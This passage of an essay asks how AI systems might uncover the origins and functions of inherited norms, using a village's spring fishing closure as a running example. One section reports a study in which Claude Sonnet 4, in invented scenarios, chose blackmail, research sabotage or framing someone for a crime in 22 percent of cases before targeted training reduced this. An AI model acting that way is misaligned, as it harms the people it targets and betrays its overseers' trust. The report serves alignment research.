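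A United States standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, includes long numbers called seeds, which determine the details of the mathematical curves that protect much internet traffic. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best explanation anyone had came from Jerry Solinas, who had worked at the agency for many years. He recalled making them from a joke sentence, something like a request to give him and a colleague a raise. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to a research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In less than half an hour, the model found that the seeds came from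 an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer, and he checked it by writing his own program. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that if the generator starts from 01:52:34 universal time on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate it produces is the seed of the P-256 curve. A wrong theory would be very unlikely to produce this match by luck, because each seed is 160 binary digits long. Someone who tried every second of two years, and the first 8,000 candidates from each, would have less than one chance in 10^36 of hitting a particular seed by accident.

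Inherited norms rarely offer a check like this. A fishing closure would fall in April whether it began for the sake of the chief's barley or to protect the fish. A clever system could write a convincing history for either origin, and we would have nothing like the 160-digit number to check it against.

The case also gives a reason to distrust the explanations that come down with a custom, since Solinas was closer to the events than anyone and still remembered them wrongly. The solution to the mystery is also incomplete. About half of the valid seeds that the program generates never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this. A few people made those choices in 1997 and published their results, while the villagers who settled on a spring closure two centuries ago left much less evidence.

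### Running history again

If the record of failed rival norms is gone, an AI system might try to replace it by simulation. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) showed that conventions can arise among language models without anyone planning them. They paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200 and had each agent pick a name from a list. Pairs scored points for picking the same name. The agents remembered only a few of their recent meetings, yet whole groups settled on a single name. Groups often favoured one name even when individual agents had shown no preference for it beforehand. A small minority that stuck to a different name could sometimes get the rest of the group to adopt it.

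This supports the view that a shared rule doesn't have to express anyone's judgment. It is much less useful for finding out which rules failed on a real coast, because the outcome depended on which language model the researchers used. The agents are also subject to survivorship bias themselves, because they learned from surviving writing, which includes nothing from villages that starved without leaving written records.

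Older simulations suggest that a seemingly pointless rule can have a function that an investigator could easily miss. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues described simulated agents that learned by trial and error to gather berries, including a poisonous kind that harmed them slowly. Some groups had a taboo only on the poisonous berry, while others also had a taboo on a harmless one. The agents with the extra taboo learned sooner to punish rule-breakers and to avoid the poisonous berry, apparently because they got more practice at enforcement. If people are similar, a rule with no direct benefit may help keep a useful rule in force. However, these agents were very simple, and people have many other ways to practise enforcing rules.

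In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) draw on such work when they assume that people generally find it hard to tell important rules from "silly" ones, since breaking either kind brings the same disapproval. They regard norms as "social technologies" that people developed by trial and error to live together while continuing to disagree. They reject the assumption, which they think is common among AI researchers, that reasonable people with enough time and information would all agree on one ethics.

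On this view, someone who asks what a norm is for should find out what quarrel it prevents. The spring closure might keep inshore and offshore crews from fighting over tangled nets, whether or not it helps the fish. An investigator who only counted fish eggs would miss this. But a custom can end a quarrel by silencing one side, as when a wife cannot sue her husband, so identifying the quarrel a norm settles does not show that the norm settles it fairly.

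### Does a rule carry over better with its reasons?

If an AI system did find out why the closure began, teaching the reason along with the rule might help. A villager who knows that the closure protects spawning fish can move it when the fish move, instead of continuing to stay ashore in April just because that is the rule.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4. They put it in invented situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 percent of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Adding the ethical reasons for declining to the examples lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered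 it to about 1 percent. Examples of the AI advising a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

Another weakness of training on cases like those in the test was that it improved the model's behaviour on the test but not on separate, broader audits. Training on the examples of advice produced better results on the audits, although those examples looked much less like the test.

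This is good evidence that a model can pick up a rule too narrowly if it sees only correct conduct. It is weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference, because the examples with reasons were also better written. When the researchers skipped having a model rewrite the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate rose to 19 percent. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

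The results give some support to Burke, who wanted people to keep the habit even after someone had found the reason for it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching principles and good examples together worked best. But they knew the reasons they were teaching. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document in which the company explains its intentions for the model and "the reasons behind them". The villagers have no such document. If they taught their children a mistaken reason for the closure, the children would apply it to new cases as faithfully as they would have applied the correct one.

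### When every village asks the same adviser

Good advice from a machine could make it harder to learn what norms do. Koralus (2025) argues this in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* by discussing nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein, who has defended nudges, holds that customs also steer people and have no special claim to be good for them. Koralus answers with what he calls the Hayekian objection, that markets and science are valuable mainly because they let people notice mistakes and adjust. A planner who asks only whether today's default is correct may weaken that ability. For example, workers who had always relied on their employer for a pension may have had little practice in planning when employers stopped providing one.

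Koralus thinks AI makes this danger greater, because people could consult the same system about almost everything. The system's picture of how the world works would then determine which options they tried. Suppose a hundred villages each ask a different adviser about their fishing rules, and each adviser is right 80 percent of the time. About twenty villages will adopt a bad rule, and they can see their neighbours doing better. If all hundred instead ask one system that is also right 80 percent of the time, there is a 20 percent chance that they all adopt a bad rule, with no village with a better rule for them to learn from.

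This is a serious objection to having one adviser, but not to using AI. Different villages could use different systems, and a system could recommend that neighbouring villages try different rules. Koralus himself expects people to need AI to cope with the number of choices they face. He wants systems that ask users questions and let them judge for themselves, though a busy fisher may well prefer an answer.

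### The spring closure, analysed

The effects of dropping a norm are the hardest to establish without a trial. If nobody has fished a bay in April for two hundred years, there are no April catch records from that period to study. An AI system can look for places where people changed a similar rule, as economists have done to study divorce laws, and can work out what a trial should measure. But it can't shorten the time a fishing trial needs for the fish to grow.

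Suppose that the villagers ask a system to investigate, and that it starts by treating the four explanations in the table below as equally likely. The system finds that other villages on the coast close their fisheries whenever their own fish spawn. It judges this six times as likely if closures began as a way to protect fish. It then finds signs in temperature records and other boats' catches that the fish now spawn further north. It judges these signs four times as likely if the fish have left as if they are still in the bay, and twice as likely if the closure never had anything to do with the fish. Multiplying these numbers together gives the following weights:

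| Explanation | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Still protects the fish | 6 × 1 = 6 | 18% |
| Protected them until they moved | 6 × 4 = 24 | 71% |
| Served only the chief | 1 × 2 = 2 | 6% |
| Lasts only because everyone expects it | 1 × 2 = 2 | 6% |

The system can now report an 82 percent chance that the closure no longer protects anything. That is far more than the villagers could have learned from the closure's age, but it is not enough to justify ending the closure everywhere at once. Fishing for twelve months instead of ten would raise the catch by a fifth, which adds up to four years' catch over twenty years. With an 82 percent chance of that gain, the expected gain is about 3.3 years' catch. If the fish are still there and the village loses them for good, it loses twenty years' catch. With an 18 percent chance of that loss, the expected loss is about 3.5 years' catch.

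A trial is the obvious next step, but opening one bay for one spring would reveal very little. Suppose the number of young fish in a bay varies by 30 percent from year to year for other reasons. Researchers would need about 37 open bays and 37 closed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth by the usual statistical standard. They would need only five or six of each to detect a fall of 60 percent. The village would have to run the trial with its neighbours or repeat it over several springs. The bays should be some distance apart, since fish that swim between them would blur the comparison.

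The villages should draw lots to decide which bays to open. Otherwise they would probably open the ones that already looked empty and learn nothing about the rest. They would need to keep counting fish until those that hatched in the first spring were large enough to catch. They should also record whether crews start to fight over nets, and whether people still guard the closed bays once they have seen boats out in April. They would have to agree before the first boat leaves on how large a fall in young fish would make them close every bay again.
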